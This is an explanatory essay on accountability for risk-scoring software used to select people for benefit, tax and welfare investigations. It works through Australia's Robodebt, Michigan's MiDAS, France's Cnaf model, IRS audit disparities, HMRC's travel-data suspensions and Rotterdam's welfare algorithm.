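# Accountability for AI-assisted ranking of people in administrative enforcement

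## What it means to rank people for enforcement

Tax authorities, benefits offices, immigration services and police forces keep files on far more people than their staff can investigate, so they have to choose whose return to audit, whose home to visit and whom to arrest. Officials have long chosen by tip-off, hunch or random draw, or by working through a whole category, such as the newly self-employed. Many agencies now use software for the first sort. The software typically computes a *risk score*, a number that estimates how likely a person or file is to have the feature the agency is looking for. The agency then orders people by score, which produces a *ranking*, and directs its limited capacity to those at the top. France's family-benefits fund ranks recipients this way to decide whose payments to check.

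The AI in these systems is often just a formula that an analyst has fitted to past cases. Its use is controversial because a person ranked near the top of the list can be visited by an inspector, required to hand over a year of bank statements or detained before anyone has established that they did anything wrong.

### Selection and determination

*Selection* is the choice to investigate, visit or pursue someone. *Determination* is the legal finding that follows an investigation, such as a debt, a penalty or a removal order. Either can be wrong when the other is right. For example, an agency can pick a woman for a bad reason and correctly find that she owes money, or pick her for a good reason and miscalculate the debt.

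Someone who disputes a determination argues about her own case, including what she earned, what evidence the agency holds, and whether it gave her notice and a hearing before it took her money. Appeal bodies exist to hear these arguments. Someone who disputes being selected for investigation has to argue about the system: whether the agency could lawfully use these data for this purpose, whether its criteria put a protected group at a disadvantage, and whether the law required facts about her in particular before an officer came to the house. She may never learn that a score existed. If the investigation clears her, she will usually have no determination to appeal, although she has already borne the burden of being investigated.

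### From records to a finding

A system that ranks people by score usually works like this:

1. The agency gathers records on everyone in the programme: claims, payments, household details, earlier contacts, sometimes data from other agencies.
2. It chooses a *target*, the outcome the model is to predict, such as an overpayment above a set amount. It also collects past cases whose outcome it knows. The recorded outcome of a past case is that case's *label*.
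3. An analyst fits a model to those cases, which means finding weights for the variables so that files with the target tend to score higher than files without it.
4. The software applies the weights to every current file and sorts the files by score.
5. A manager draws a line across the list.
6. An official receives the files above the line and opens an investigation, or drops the file if the rules allow.
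7. Investigators write letters, hold interviews, visit homes or request bank records.
8. The agency makes a finding, which it can later use as a label for the next model.

Only the finding is a determination. Everything up to the official's choice is part of selection, and much of it consists of policy decisions that look technical. For example, an agency must decide whether to look for deliberate fraud or for any overpayment over a few hundred euros. That decision determines who ranks highest, and no statistical method can make it for the agency.

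Who is selected also depends on how a manager sets the threshold. A manager can set a fixed cut-off, so that every file above a certain score goes to an investigator, or a capacity limit, so that the top 1,000 files go, whatever their scores. Under a capacity limit, whether the agency selects a person also depends on everybody else's score and on the number of investigators. A person who wasn't selected before can be selected because the agency hired more staff, even if nothing in her file has changed.

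### Four tools that pick people out

Public debate tends to call any such software "the algorithm", which hides differences that matter for anyone who wants to object.

Hand-written rules are conditions that officials write themselves, such as "flag any claimant who has changed address twice in a year". Anyone who obtains a rule can read it, but reading it doesn't show whether it picks out the right people, and an agency can use a rule for years without testing that.

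Data matching compares two sets of records about the same person and flags a discrepancy, such as a gap between the income a claimant declared and the income an employer reported to the tax office. The discrepancy is evidence against that person only if both records measure the same thing over the same period, but it looks like evidence even when they don't, because it concerns her specifically.

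A statistical score reflects how closely a person's file resembles past files in which investigators found the target outcome. A person can therefore score high even if their records contain no discrepancies.

Map and search tools combine records to show an officer where people are, or let the officer filter people by nationality, age or address. They do not estimate anyone's conduct. ELITE, a map-based tool used in US immigration enforcement, is one example. The priorities come from the filters the officer sets and from whatever the screen displays first, so someone challenging their ranking would want the search log more than a model's weights. Agencies also combine these tools with others, for instance by feeding data-match results into a score.

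### A worked example

Suppose a benefits agency pays 100,000 recipients, of whom 2%, or 2,000 people, have a serious overpayment. That 2% is the *base rate*, the share of a group that has the feature the agency is looking for. The agency has enough staff to check 1,000 files. It could choose them at random, or it could take the 1,000 that a model ranks highest. The model's *precision* is 15%, meaning that 15% of the people it selects turn out to have a serious overpayment.

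| | Random draw | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Files checked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Serious overpayments found | about 20 | 150 |
| People investigated for nothing | about 980 | 850 |
| Precision | 2% | 15% |
| False discovery rate | 98% | 85% |
| False positive rate | 1.0% | 0.87% |
| Serious overpayments missed | about 1,980 | 1,850 |

People the model selects are 7.5 times as likely to have a serious overpayment as people selected at random. An agency that can make 1,000 checks has a real reason to prefer the model, since it recovers far more money and checks 130 fewer people unnecessarily. Even so, a recipient who receives the letter is much more likely than not to have no serious overpayment.

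The two error rates in the table are easy to confuse. The *false discovery rate*, or one minus precision, is the share of selected people whom the agency selected wrongly, here 850 out of 1,000. The *false positive rate* divides the same 850 people by all 98,000 people without a serious overpayment, which gives 0.87%. A spokesman can therefore choose whether to say that the system wrongly selects fewer than one in a hundred people or that 85 in a hundred of its selections are wrong.

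The base rate ties the measures together. Write $b$ for the base rate, $t$ for the share of people with the feature whom the agency selects, and $f$ for the false positive rate. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,t}{b\,t + (1-b)\,f}$$

In the example, $b$ is 0.02, $t$ is 150 out of 2,000, or 0.075, and $f$ is about 0.0087, which gives the 15% precision. If $t$ and $f$ stay the same, precision rises to about 49% in a programme where 10% of recipients have a serious overpayment and falls to about 4% where only 0.5% have one. A precision figure from one programme therefore does not carry over to another. Precision also varies within a single list. If the agency doubles its staff, the next 1,000 files will have lower scores, and a smaller share of them will normally contain a serious overpayment.

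### When software makes the finding

A precision of 15% may be good enough for sending letters that ask to see some payslips, but it is far too low for demanding repayment. If the agency in the example had demanded repayment from all 1,000 people at the top of its list, 850 of the demands would have been wrong. Australia and the US state of Michigan each used data matches in place of investigations, so people lost money because of errors that might otherwise have led only to an interview.

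Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, spread a benefit recipient's taxed income evenly across the fortnights in a period and compared the result with what the person had declared for each fortnight. Someone who earned A$13,000 in six months and nothing in the next six would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight, even when she had truthfully reported zero. The government conceded a test case in 2019, and the judge found "no probative material" for the assumption of even earnings, according to orders quoted in The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. It declared that debts based solely on averaging were invalid and approved a A$112 million settlement on top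 of refunds. In June 2026 the court approved a further A$548.5 million, of which about 125,000 claimants share A$475 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Payments are due by the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

Michigan's MiDAS, the unemployment agency's fraud-detection system, had almost the same flaw, and it led to accusations of fraud. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the system averaged a claimant's quarterly income over every week of the quarter, even if the claimant had truthfully reported no income in some weeks. A discrepancy triggered a questionnaire, and the system applied fixed if-then rules to the answers to reach a finding. Failure to return the form led to a finding of fraud,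 according to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The agency stopped making automatic findings in August 2015. The Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that claimants could seek damages from the state for the alleged denial of due process. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval of a $20 million settlement.

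The widely cited 93% error rate for MiDAS comes from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), which reported on an early review of only some of the cases. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives results from the completed review, which covered fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. The lower rate suggests that investigators caught some errors, although their cases may have differed from the start, and 44% is still a high reversal rate. In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received too much money but had not meant to defraud anyone, so a system that only selected people for a conversation might have done tolerably well on the same data.

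The Australian litigation also shows that a complaint about selection may achieve little if a sound determination follows. About 202,000 of the roughly 648,000 people in the 2021 class action received no financial benefit from the settlement. Their debts were based on payslips, bank statements and other information they had supplied. They could have won only by showing that an unlawful Robodebt notice or an earlier averaged debt tainted a later debt based on accurate figures, and the judge thought that argument more likely than not to fail. The judge was assessing the prospects of money claims under Australian law in order to approve a settlement, and did not decide how a court would treat a claim that the selection itself was discriminatory.

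### Accountable to whom

The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability narrowly, in a way that suits this subject. He describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential. The forum need not punish anyone, but without that possibility the actor is only handing out information. Publishing a model's source code likewise does not make an agency accountable, because it does not oblige any particular body to scrutinise the code.

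The possible forums for a ranking system include courts, auditors, regulators such as data-protection authorities, legislatures, and the person affected. Bovens notes that forums apply different criteria and may reach different verdicts on the same conduct. In the worked example, an auditor might be satisfied that the model found 150 overpayments where a random draw would have found 20, while a court might be troubled by the other 850 people and want to know who they were and why the agency chose them.

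A forum also needs to know whom to question. An analyst picked the variables, a manager set the threshold, a contractor may have written the code, and an official opened the file. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and the easiest way around it is to hold the organisation to account as a single body. The Robodebt class action ended that way, with the Commonwealth paying. The Federal Court of Australia concluded that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful. Two years later, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and that the government consider giving some body the power to monitor and audit such decisions. In Bovens's terms, the commission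 asked for better information and a standing forum to use it.

The person affected is the weakest forum on the list because she can ask for reasons but cannot impose consequences without the support of a court, an ombudsman or some other body. Reasons alone may not help her much either. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) distinguishes explaining why a decision came out as it did from contesting whether it was correct or lawful. Ranking makes contestation even harder because, under a capacity limit, the agency selects her for having a higher score than other people, so even a full copy of her own file would not show her whether it applied the ranking correctly.

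## What the score is built to find

Two agencies have shared enough information to show how the choice of target shapes a ranking. The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf), France's family-benefits fund, began using a new model in January 2026 and published its variables and weights. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps its formulas confidential, but it gave researchers enough tax returns and audit results to simulate what would happen if it chose a different target.

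### Six hundred euros over six months

The local offices in Cnaf's network pay 13.8 million households family benefits, housing aid, a minimum income (the RSA) and an in-work benefit for low earners. The amounts depend largely on what households declare, and the rules are complicated, so mistakes are common. In 2024 the offices carried out 31.5 million checks, 92% of which were automatic corrections using data from other public bodies.

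A risk model supplied 166,000 of the checks, less than 1% of the total. But a third of these were on-site checks, in which a sworn inspector with special powers examines a household's circumstances. According to Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), the model accounted for 46% of all on-site checks that year.

The model's target is an overpayment that totalled at least €600 and lasted at least six months. Inspectors who checked 12,000 randomly drawn files found such an overpayment in 18% of them. Cnaf set the six-month minimum to leave out overpayments that would have disappeared without an inspection. Because the target records only whether the total reached €600, an overpayment of €700 counts as much as one of €7,000.

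Neither condition depends on intent. Cnaf says these checks look for errors in declarations, and only 7% of the 166,000 checks, about 11,600, led to a finding of fraud. The previous model, in use from late 2019 and with the same target, selected those checks. An honest mistake of €600 over six months counts as a hit just as a lie does, so the 7% is not the model's precision. But it does show that the model is not a fraud detector, which would need fraud findings as its labels.

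The threshold has stayed at €600 while prices and benefits have risen, and Cnaf acknowledges that it now covers more people. Figures in Cnaf's *Modèle DMDE 2018*, a table of the previous model's variables, imply that about 11% of files randomly checked in 2016 and 2017 were in the target, compared with 18% in the newer sample. Benefit reforms probably explain part of the rise. Still, by leaving the threshold unchanged, Cnaf decided how large an error must be to be worth an inspector's time.

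Nobody could say what effect a threshold of €1,000 would have had, according to Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025), the minutes of a working group of the fund's ethics committee. Cnaf had looked at descriptive statistics for other thresholds and found none more suitable, but measuring who would rise or fall in the ranking would have required building a second model, which it considered a disproportionate amount of work.

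### Why only overpayments

Cnaf describes its aim as paying the right amount at the right time. Underpaying a household fails that aim as much as overpaying one, and members of the ethics committee questioned why the model is built to find only overpayments.

Cnaf answers in its *Séance du comité d’éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes* (2025) that if no inspector steps in, recipients or their local office eventually correct about 90% of underpayments but only 40% of overpayments. Inspectors' time is scarce, so it makes sense to spend it on errors that would otherwise persist.

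This is a good argument, but it depends on the judgment that an underpayment is a minor problem if someone eventually corrects it. A family that was short of rent for a year might disagree. The argument also leaves out people who never claimed what they were due. Cnaf uses its data in separate campaigns to reach them, notably for the in-work benefit, and agreed to devote part of the committee's next session to that subject.

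The amounts that checks find don't settle the matter either. Cnaf's *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026) reports that all checks in 2025 found €1.27 billion in overpayments and €408.9 million in underpayments, a ratio of about three to one. But the split was close to even for automatic checks, which found €243 million in overpayments and €200 million in underpayments, while on-site checks found €420 million and €57 million. On-site checks no doubt turn up different kinds of error, but a model trained to find overpayments also supplied almost half the names for them in 2024. Their lopsided results are therefore weak evidence that errors mostly favour the recipient.

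### What Cnaf left out of the model

The 12,000 files came from annual random checks covering October 2021 to March 2023. Random selection avoids the selective labels problem, in which an agency knows outcomes only for people it had already chosen to investigate. Cnaf then fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes that gives each variable a readable weight. It freezes the weights for several years, so the results of new checks don't change the score during that time.

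The score has two versions. Since March 2025, recipients of the RSA and the in-work benefit across France have received income declarations already filled in with data from employers and social-security bodies, which removes a large source of error. Because a check covers the previous two years, Cnaf built a 17-variable model for the months before pre-filling and an 11-variable model for the months after. Until March 2027, it combines the two scores in proportion to the time each covers. After that, only the newer version will remain.

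The 11-variable model adds a variable for downward corrections to pre-filled income. If a household has made at least two such corrections, averaging more than €150 a month, and the specialist unit has not examined them, the model multiplies the household's odds of being in the target by 2.9. Cnaf told its committee that such corrections are rare and usually mistaken, while accepting that the pre-filled data are sometimes wrong or late. A recipient can therefore move up the list by using her right to correct the state's figure.

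Cnaf decided to keep a sensitive variable only if benefit law could explain its link to overpayments. It dropped gender and address because no benefit rule would make either a cause of error. It kept children's ages because entitlements stop at particular birthdays. Disability benefits also passed this test but added too little statistically to make the final list.

Cnaf made an exception for nationality, which it removed as particularly sensitive. Benefit law sets special conditions for foreign nationals, and Cnaf says these can lead to overpayments. It also excluded behaviour, such as phone calls and log-ins, along with earlier checks and disputes. The previous model had used many of these factors, and multiplied a household's odds by 1.6 for a claimant from outside the EU, by 1.7 for a lone parent and by 3.3 for a dispute in the past year.

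The list changes little without them. When Cnaf compared the old and new models for its committee, it found no great differences for most of the groups it studied. Lone parents made up 43% of the highest-scoring 5% of files under both the 2018 model and the new 17-variable model, which has no variable for lone parenthood. Under the 11-variable model they make up 40%. The main reason is that 31% of lone parents have an overpayment of the kind the model is built to find, compared with 18% of all recipients. Other variables also reflect the benefits lone parents tend to receive.

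The threshold also pulls the ranking towards people who depend on benefits. A household that receives €150 a month would have to be overpaid by two-thirds of its benefit for six months to reach €600. One that receives €1,500 a month reaches it with an error of under 7% over the same period. Cnaf gives the same explanation for why larger payments raise the score. The digital-rights association La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations are challenging the system before France's highest administrative court. Their filing, *Mémoire en observations* (2026), quotes Cnaf as conceding that its targeting leans towards low incomes "par construction" (by construction), and argues that this design is itself discriminatory.

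Cnaf replies that a random draw, or a list of the largest payments, would lead to more checks on households with no income. Its figures fit that claim. Households with no income have less to report incorrectly, and 15% of them were in the target, compared with 26% of those earning less than 0.4 times the minimum wage and 4% of those earning at least twice the minimum.

The November working group went further and called random selection the only alternative to using variables that reflect a household's economic situation. That seems too strong. Cnaf could, for instance, define a serious overpayment as a share of what the household receives. Poorer households would probably still rank above richer ones, which receive few income-tested benefits, but larger payments would no longer raise the score as automatically.

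### Working out a score by hand

Because Cnaf published the weights, anyone can see what they do to a particular household. Logistic regression works with odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A 20% probability is odds of 0.25. If $p$ is the probability that a file is in the target, the model is

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{\beta_0} \times OR_1 \times OR_2 \times \dots \times OR_k$$

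Here $\beta_0$ is the intercept, which sets the odds for a reference household. Each $OR$ is an *odds ratio*, the factor by which one characteristic multiplies those odds. A characteristic in the reference category has an odds ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

Take a couple in which one partner has no job. They have a child over 19 at home, draw more than €250 a month of in-work benefit, and receive between €200 and €1,400 a month in benefits overall.

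| Characteristic | 17-variable model | 11-variable model |
|---|---|---|
| Partner without work | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Child over 19 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| In-work benefit above €250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Total benefits of €200 to €1,400 a month | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Product of the four | about 7.9 | about 12.8 |

Under the 17-variable model, these four characteristics multiply the odds by about 7.9 relative to the reference household. This multiplier is enough to compare the household with any other whose characteristics are known, because everyone's odds contain the same factor $e^{\beta_0}$. Changing that factor would raise or lower all the scores without changing their order.

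The odds ratios alone don't show how likely an overpayment is. If the reference household had a 2% probability of being in the target, this household would have a 14% probability. Starting from 5%, it would have 29%, and from 10%, 47%. The tables of odds ratios don't include the intercept, which is needed to know which of these applies. Cnaf has also put the source code online, and its press kit *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) says the code shows how the weights combine into a score.

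In the last of those cases, multiplying the odds by 7.9 raises the probability from 10% to 47%, which is only 4.7 times as high. Cnaf confused odds with probability in the reading note to its 2018 table, which describes an odds ratio of 1.6 as a probability 1.6 times higher.

A real household like this one would probably score higher. People who claim the in-work benefit file a quarterly declaration that includes a question about alimony, and the 17-variable model multiplies the odds by 1.9 for anyone who files it, whether or not they report any. That alone raises the product from 7.9 to 15. For most of the people affected, the increase comes from having to file the declaration, although the variable's name suggests that the model penalises alimony.

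Each model has its own intercept and reference household, so the table's higher figure for the 11-variable model (12.8, against 7.9) doesn't show that the household is riskier under that model. If the live score averages the two probabilities, even the order of households depends on both intercepts until 2027.

### How the IRS selects low earners

Researchers have rebuilt the IRS's selection with different targets, a test that Cnaf considered too laborious. Their work centres on the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which tops up the wages of low- and middle-income workers. The credit is refundable, so the government pays it even to someone who owes no tax. In 2014 it was worth up to $6,143 for a family with three or more children.

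For most claimants, an audit is a letter asking for documents. In about two-thirds of cases, the IRS sends the letter before paying the refund and holds the refund in the meantime. If it receives no reply by the deadline, it generally disallows the claim. A programme called the Dependent Database selected about three-quarters of the audited EITC returns for 2014. It combines rules with risk scores, and no examiner looks at the returns before it selects them.

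Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, examined about 148 million returns for 2014 and the 780,000 or so audits that followed. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated each filer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways: by weighting each return by that probability, and by regressing audits on it. Let $Y$ be whether the IRS audited a return, $B$ whether the filer is Black, $b$ the estimated probability and $D$ the true gap. In a large sample the two estimates approach

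$$D_{\text{weighted}} = D - \frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(Y,B\mid b)]}{\mathrm{Var}(B)} \qquad D_{\text{regression}} = D + \frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(Y,b\mid B)]}{\mathrm{Var}(b)}$$

If both covariances are positive, the weighted estimate is too low and the regression estimate is too high, so the true value lies between them. The team matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, where people state their own race, and found that both covariances were positive. The method also requires the estimated probabilities to be roughly accurate, and correcting them against the same records barely changed the result.

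The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The lower figure comes from the weighted estimate, which puts the rates at 1.24% and 0.43%. In the researchers' main breakdown, only about a fifth of the gap arises because Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often and the IRS audits claimants heavily. Differences among EITC claimants account for 70% to 73% of the gap, as the IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. Since the selection is largely automated and race is not an input, Elzayn and colleagues looked for the cause in what the software was designed to find.

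### The same claimants under another target

A taxpayer can pay too little by claiming a credit she isn't entitled to, or by hiding income. According to public documents, the Dependent Database looks for people who don't qualify for refundable credits. To see what difference that makes, the researchers used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected returns from 2010 to 2014, in which examiners had checked each return almost line by line. They ranked the EITC claimants in this sample by various targets and simulated auditing the top 1.45%, roughly the group's real audit rate.

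| Basis of selection | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underreported tax per selected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| True total underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

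Switching the target from overclaimed credits to all underreported tax reverses the disparity. No agency could use the "true" rows, because it would have to know audit results before choosing whom to audit, but they separate the effect of the target from the effect of prediction quality. Even with perfect predictions, an agency would still select Black claimants almost twice as often as others if it targeted overclaimed credits, but less than half as often if it targeted underreported tax.

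Ranking returns by overclaimed credits finds different mistakes from ranking them by unpaid tax. Among returns with the largest true credit overclaims, 80% wrongly claimed a dependant. Among those with the most unpaid tax, 86% had understated business income, sometimes by so much that a well-paid person appeared to qualify for a credit meant for low earners. The value of a credit limits how much anyone can overclaim, but there is no such limit on hidden income. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that 27% of Black claimants and 16% of others had wrongly claimed a dependant, while people with the largest amounts of hidden business income were disproportionately not Black.

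The target explains only part of the actual gap of 1.96 percentage points. A perfect search for credit overclaims would have produced a gap of 1.08 points. The researchers' own model for predicting overclaims, built from much the same data as the IRS had, produced a gap of 1.75 points, so prediction errors probably widened the gap that the target created.

A target can shift audits between income groups as well as racial groups. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), Emily Black and four co-authors used IRS data to study vertical equity, the idea that the burden of enforcement should take account of differences in income. They found that more flexible classification models moved audits from high-income to middle-income taxpayers. A classification model predicts whether a return is wrong, usually by more than a set amount, while a regression model can predict how many dollars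 are missing. Cnaf's target is also yes-or-no. In a tax system, such a target could favour the rich, because a very large understatement gets no more priority than one just over the threshold. The racial gap seems to have a different source, since Elzayn and colleagues found evidence that it did not come from the choice between classification and regression.

If the IRS changed the target, the share of selected EITC returns with substantial business income would jump from 3% to 93%. Auditing one of these returns cost it $369.70 in examiner time, against $23.09 for other EITC returns, so the same number of audits would cost roughly $310 more per return on average. The average tax found would rise by about $4,200, going by the two prediction rows in the table. The extra revenue easily covers the cost on paper, and Elzayn and colleagues reached a similar result with a higher estimate of costs.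 But the revenue figure is the tax that auditors identify, before appeals and unpaid debts. The IRS also can't train experienced examiners quickly, so in the short run it would probably have to audit fewer claimants.

Checking more business deductions by post would reduce the cost. The IRS announced in 2023 that it planned to study this, according to Elzayn and colleagues. Because the agency keeps its selection criteria confidential, outsiders can't inspect the formula to see whether its target has changed since then.

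### Does the law choose the target?

An official might say, with some truth, that none of this is a value judgment because the agency merely enforces the legislature's rules. The law decides what counts as an error, and that affects who makes one. To claim a child for the EITC, a taxpayer must be related to the child in one of several listed ways and live with the child for more than half the year. Someone who helps to raise an unmarried partner's child generally can't claim the child. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that such rules lead Black families to make errors more often because marriage rates differ. The IRS can't rewrite the rules, and it doesn't set its own budget.

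The defence does not justify the choice of which errors to pursue first. Hiding business income is as unlawful as claiming the wrong child, and Elzayn and colleagues state that Congress does not compel the IRS to put credit overclaims ahead of other underreporting. Federal law on improper payments effectively requires a minimum number of random research audits of EITC returns, but it does not directly set how many claimants the IRS selects for ordinary audits. The high audit rate goes back to a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration and House Republicans preserved funding for the credit in exchange for tougher enforcement. Such political pressure may explain the priority, but it does not legally require the IRS to rank returns by credit overclaims.

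The French case is even clearer. Cnaf compared several possible targets before keeping the old one, so the law almost certainly did not prescribe €600 and six months. Cnaf's duty to pay people correctly would also have supported a search for underpayments as well as overpayments.

Once an agency can't rely on the statute, it has to defend the target on its merits. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* notes that the share of EITC money paid improperly rose from 24% in 2020 to 32% in 2022, and that the IRS can close an average audit of a claimant in five hours, while the returns of the very rich take far more work. A tax authority with few skilled examiners and a programme that pays about a third of its money improperly has a reasonable case for auditing those claimants.

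However, cheap audits don't necessarily bring in the most revenue per dollar spent. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an extra dollar spent auditing taxpayers above the 90th income percentile brings in more than $12, while a dollar spent below the median brings in $5. Those figures cover taxpayers in general and don't show what the next EITC audit would yield. But given those figures, anyone who defends the focus on credits on revenue grounds needs to justify that claim. An agency could still argue that wrongly paying out a benefit is worse than failing to collect the same amount in tax, which would be a value judgment about whose errors matter more.

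## Errors in the data and labels behind a score

An agency can choose a defensible target for prediction and still rank the wrong people. Its records may be false, or may measure something other than what officials think. Its labels may reflect an investigator's judgment more than a person's conduct, and it has labels only for people someone chose to investigate. The people it scores today may also differ from those in the cases it used to build the model. Fixing one of these errors often leaves the others in place, so each needs its own remedy.

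### Flights nobody took

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Between August and October 2025 it suspended payments to 23,794 claimants because travel records suggested that they had left the country. By April 2026 it had accepted that 14,156 (59%) could keep the benefit, had found 9,010 (38%) ineligible and had not settled the rest, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

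HMRC used a data match rather than a score. The Home Office compared claimants with airline data and returned the names of those who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. But the airline data are mainly details passengers give before they travel, so a person who books a flight and stays at home can still appear to have left. One mother was in hospital with sepsis at the time of a flight she never checked in for, according to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data*. The match also covered only flights, so someone who flew out and came back by ferry, by train or across the Irish land border seemed never to have returned.

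HMRC knew about many of these gaps. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first searched payroll-tax records for signs that the claimant still had a job in the UK, which removed 13% of the matches they investigated. HMRC had only temporary staff for the full rollout, judged the payroll check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process, after the suspension. When HMRC brought back a simpler version in late October, it cleared 5,327 people, or 22% of everyone HMRC had suspended. This version was less rigorous than the pilot's, which might have cleared fewer people.

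HMRC stopped opening new cases at the end of October, apologised, and let people confirm by telephone that they lived in the UK. It began opening cases again in March 2026, at 50 a week and soon 100. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants. It now runs the payroll check first, uses ferry and rail data, and leaves out Northern Ireland residents who travel to Ireland. It also gives claimants at least a month to reply before it suspends anything. This last change probably matters most, because when the data are wrong, most claimants now have to do some paperwork instead of losing their income.

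The 59% and 38% figures are uncertain. Some ineligible people may have convinced HMRC by telephone that they were eligible, since it asked them for no documents. HMRC also ends payments to people who don't reply, so some of the 9,010 may have been entitled to the money but missed a letter.

### Labels that depend on judgment

If HMRC trained a model on those outcomes, some of the labels would mark people as ineligible because they had not replied. Labels taken from the original findings of Michigan's unemployment agency would have been worse, because they would have included thousands of fraud accusations that reviewers later reversed.

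Rotterdam trained a model on its investigators' findings. The Dutch city pays welfare to about 30,000 people, and in 2017 it began ranking them with software built by the consulting firm Accenture. People in the top 10% could be investigated, and the city investigated about 1,000 high scorers in an average year. Some had to send in bank statements, and investigators visited others at home, where they looked through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

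Rotterdam labelled each past case "yes fraud" or "no fraud", but "yes" included unintentional breaches, so someone who misread a form got the same label as someone who hid a job. WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) reports that the city attributes many breaches to a rule that welfare recipients must immediately report small changes in their lives, through a process that many of them don't understand.

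The model used 315 variables, including age, sex, neighbourhood, children, past relationships, debts, language skills and contacts with the welfare office. Of these, 54 were caseworkers' own assessments, such as whether a client's clothes and make-up suited a job application, or how well she coped with setbacks. These inputs raise the same difficulty as labels, because two caseworkers can describe the same client differently.

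Converting the caseworkers' notes into data made the errors in them worse. In the field for general observations, the software turned any comment into a 1 and a blank into a 0, so praise and criticism had the same effect on the score. The caseworkers' manual didn't mention that the model would use their notes. Another variable recorded each client's language as a number. About half the people in the data had a 0, and the city could not explain what 0 meant.

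### Cases that somebody chose to investigate

Rotterdam's training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. It had picked some at random, some after anonymous tips, and some through themed checks, such as one on all the men in a particular postcode. Once the model was running, cases it had selected were added to the training data. About half the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of recipients whom the city investigated at random.

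This gap is a sign of the *selective labels* problem. Suppose 20% of men and 20% of women on welfare have broken a rule. An agency investigates men at random and women only after tips, and half the tips are right. Its records will show violations by 20% of the men it investigated and 50% of the women. A model fitted to those records will score women higher, even if every label is correct. Rotterdam officials declined to explain how they had chosen each case, so nobody outside the city knows whether something like this happened there.

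The selection also left some groups barely represented. If the data had matched the welfare population, about 880 of the cases would have been people under 27, but only 52 were. Age still influenced the score more than any other variable, and being young raised the score. How the city came to investigate those 52 people could therefore have affected the ranking of every young recipient.

Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. If that refers to precision, about 32% of the people it selected had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random draw. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance curve for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh if the 50% figure is right, but the model was only one and a half times as good as chance, when a perfect model would be almost five times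 as good at a base rate of 21%.

### Changing one trait at a time

*Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes how Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom that worked with WIRED, obtained the system. The newsroom's reporters used freedom-of-information law to get the source code and, after months of negotiation, the model file. The city refused to release the training data and sent charts of each variable instead, but the reporters found that the file containing the charts also contained the underlying rows, without names.

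They ran two kinds of test. One compared the scores of real groups, such as the men and women in the data. The other compared the scores from two copies of the data that were identical except that everyone was a man in one and a woman in the other, so any difference had to come from the sex variable. They counted a score as high-risk if it would fall in the top 10% of the training data.

The two tests can give quite different results. Parents appeared in the high-risk group at about 1.7 times their share of the data, but the factor fell to 1.09 when the reporters gave everyone one child and changed nothing else. Most of the overrepresentation thus came from other traits common among parents, such as past relationships. Women's average score was only 0.01 higher than men's, but other traits had partly offset the effect of sex. When the reporters changed only sex, the gap grew to almost 0.02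 and women became 1.25 times as likely as men to be high-risk.

Language had a stronger effect. Lighthouse Reports changed all the variables on Dutch proficiency together and found that people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to be rated high-risk as people with good Dutch.

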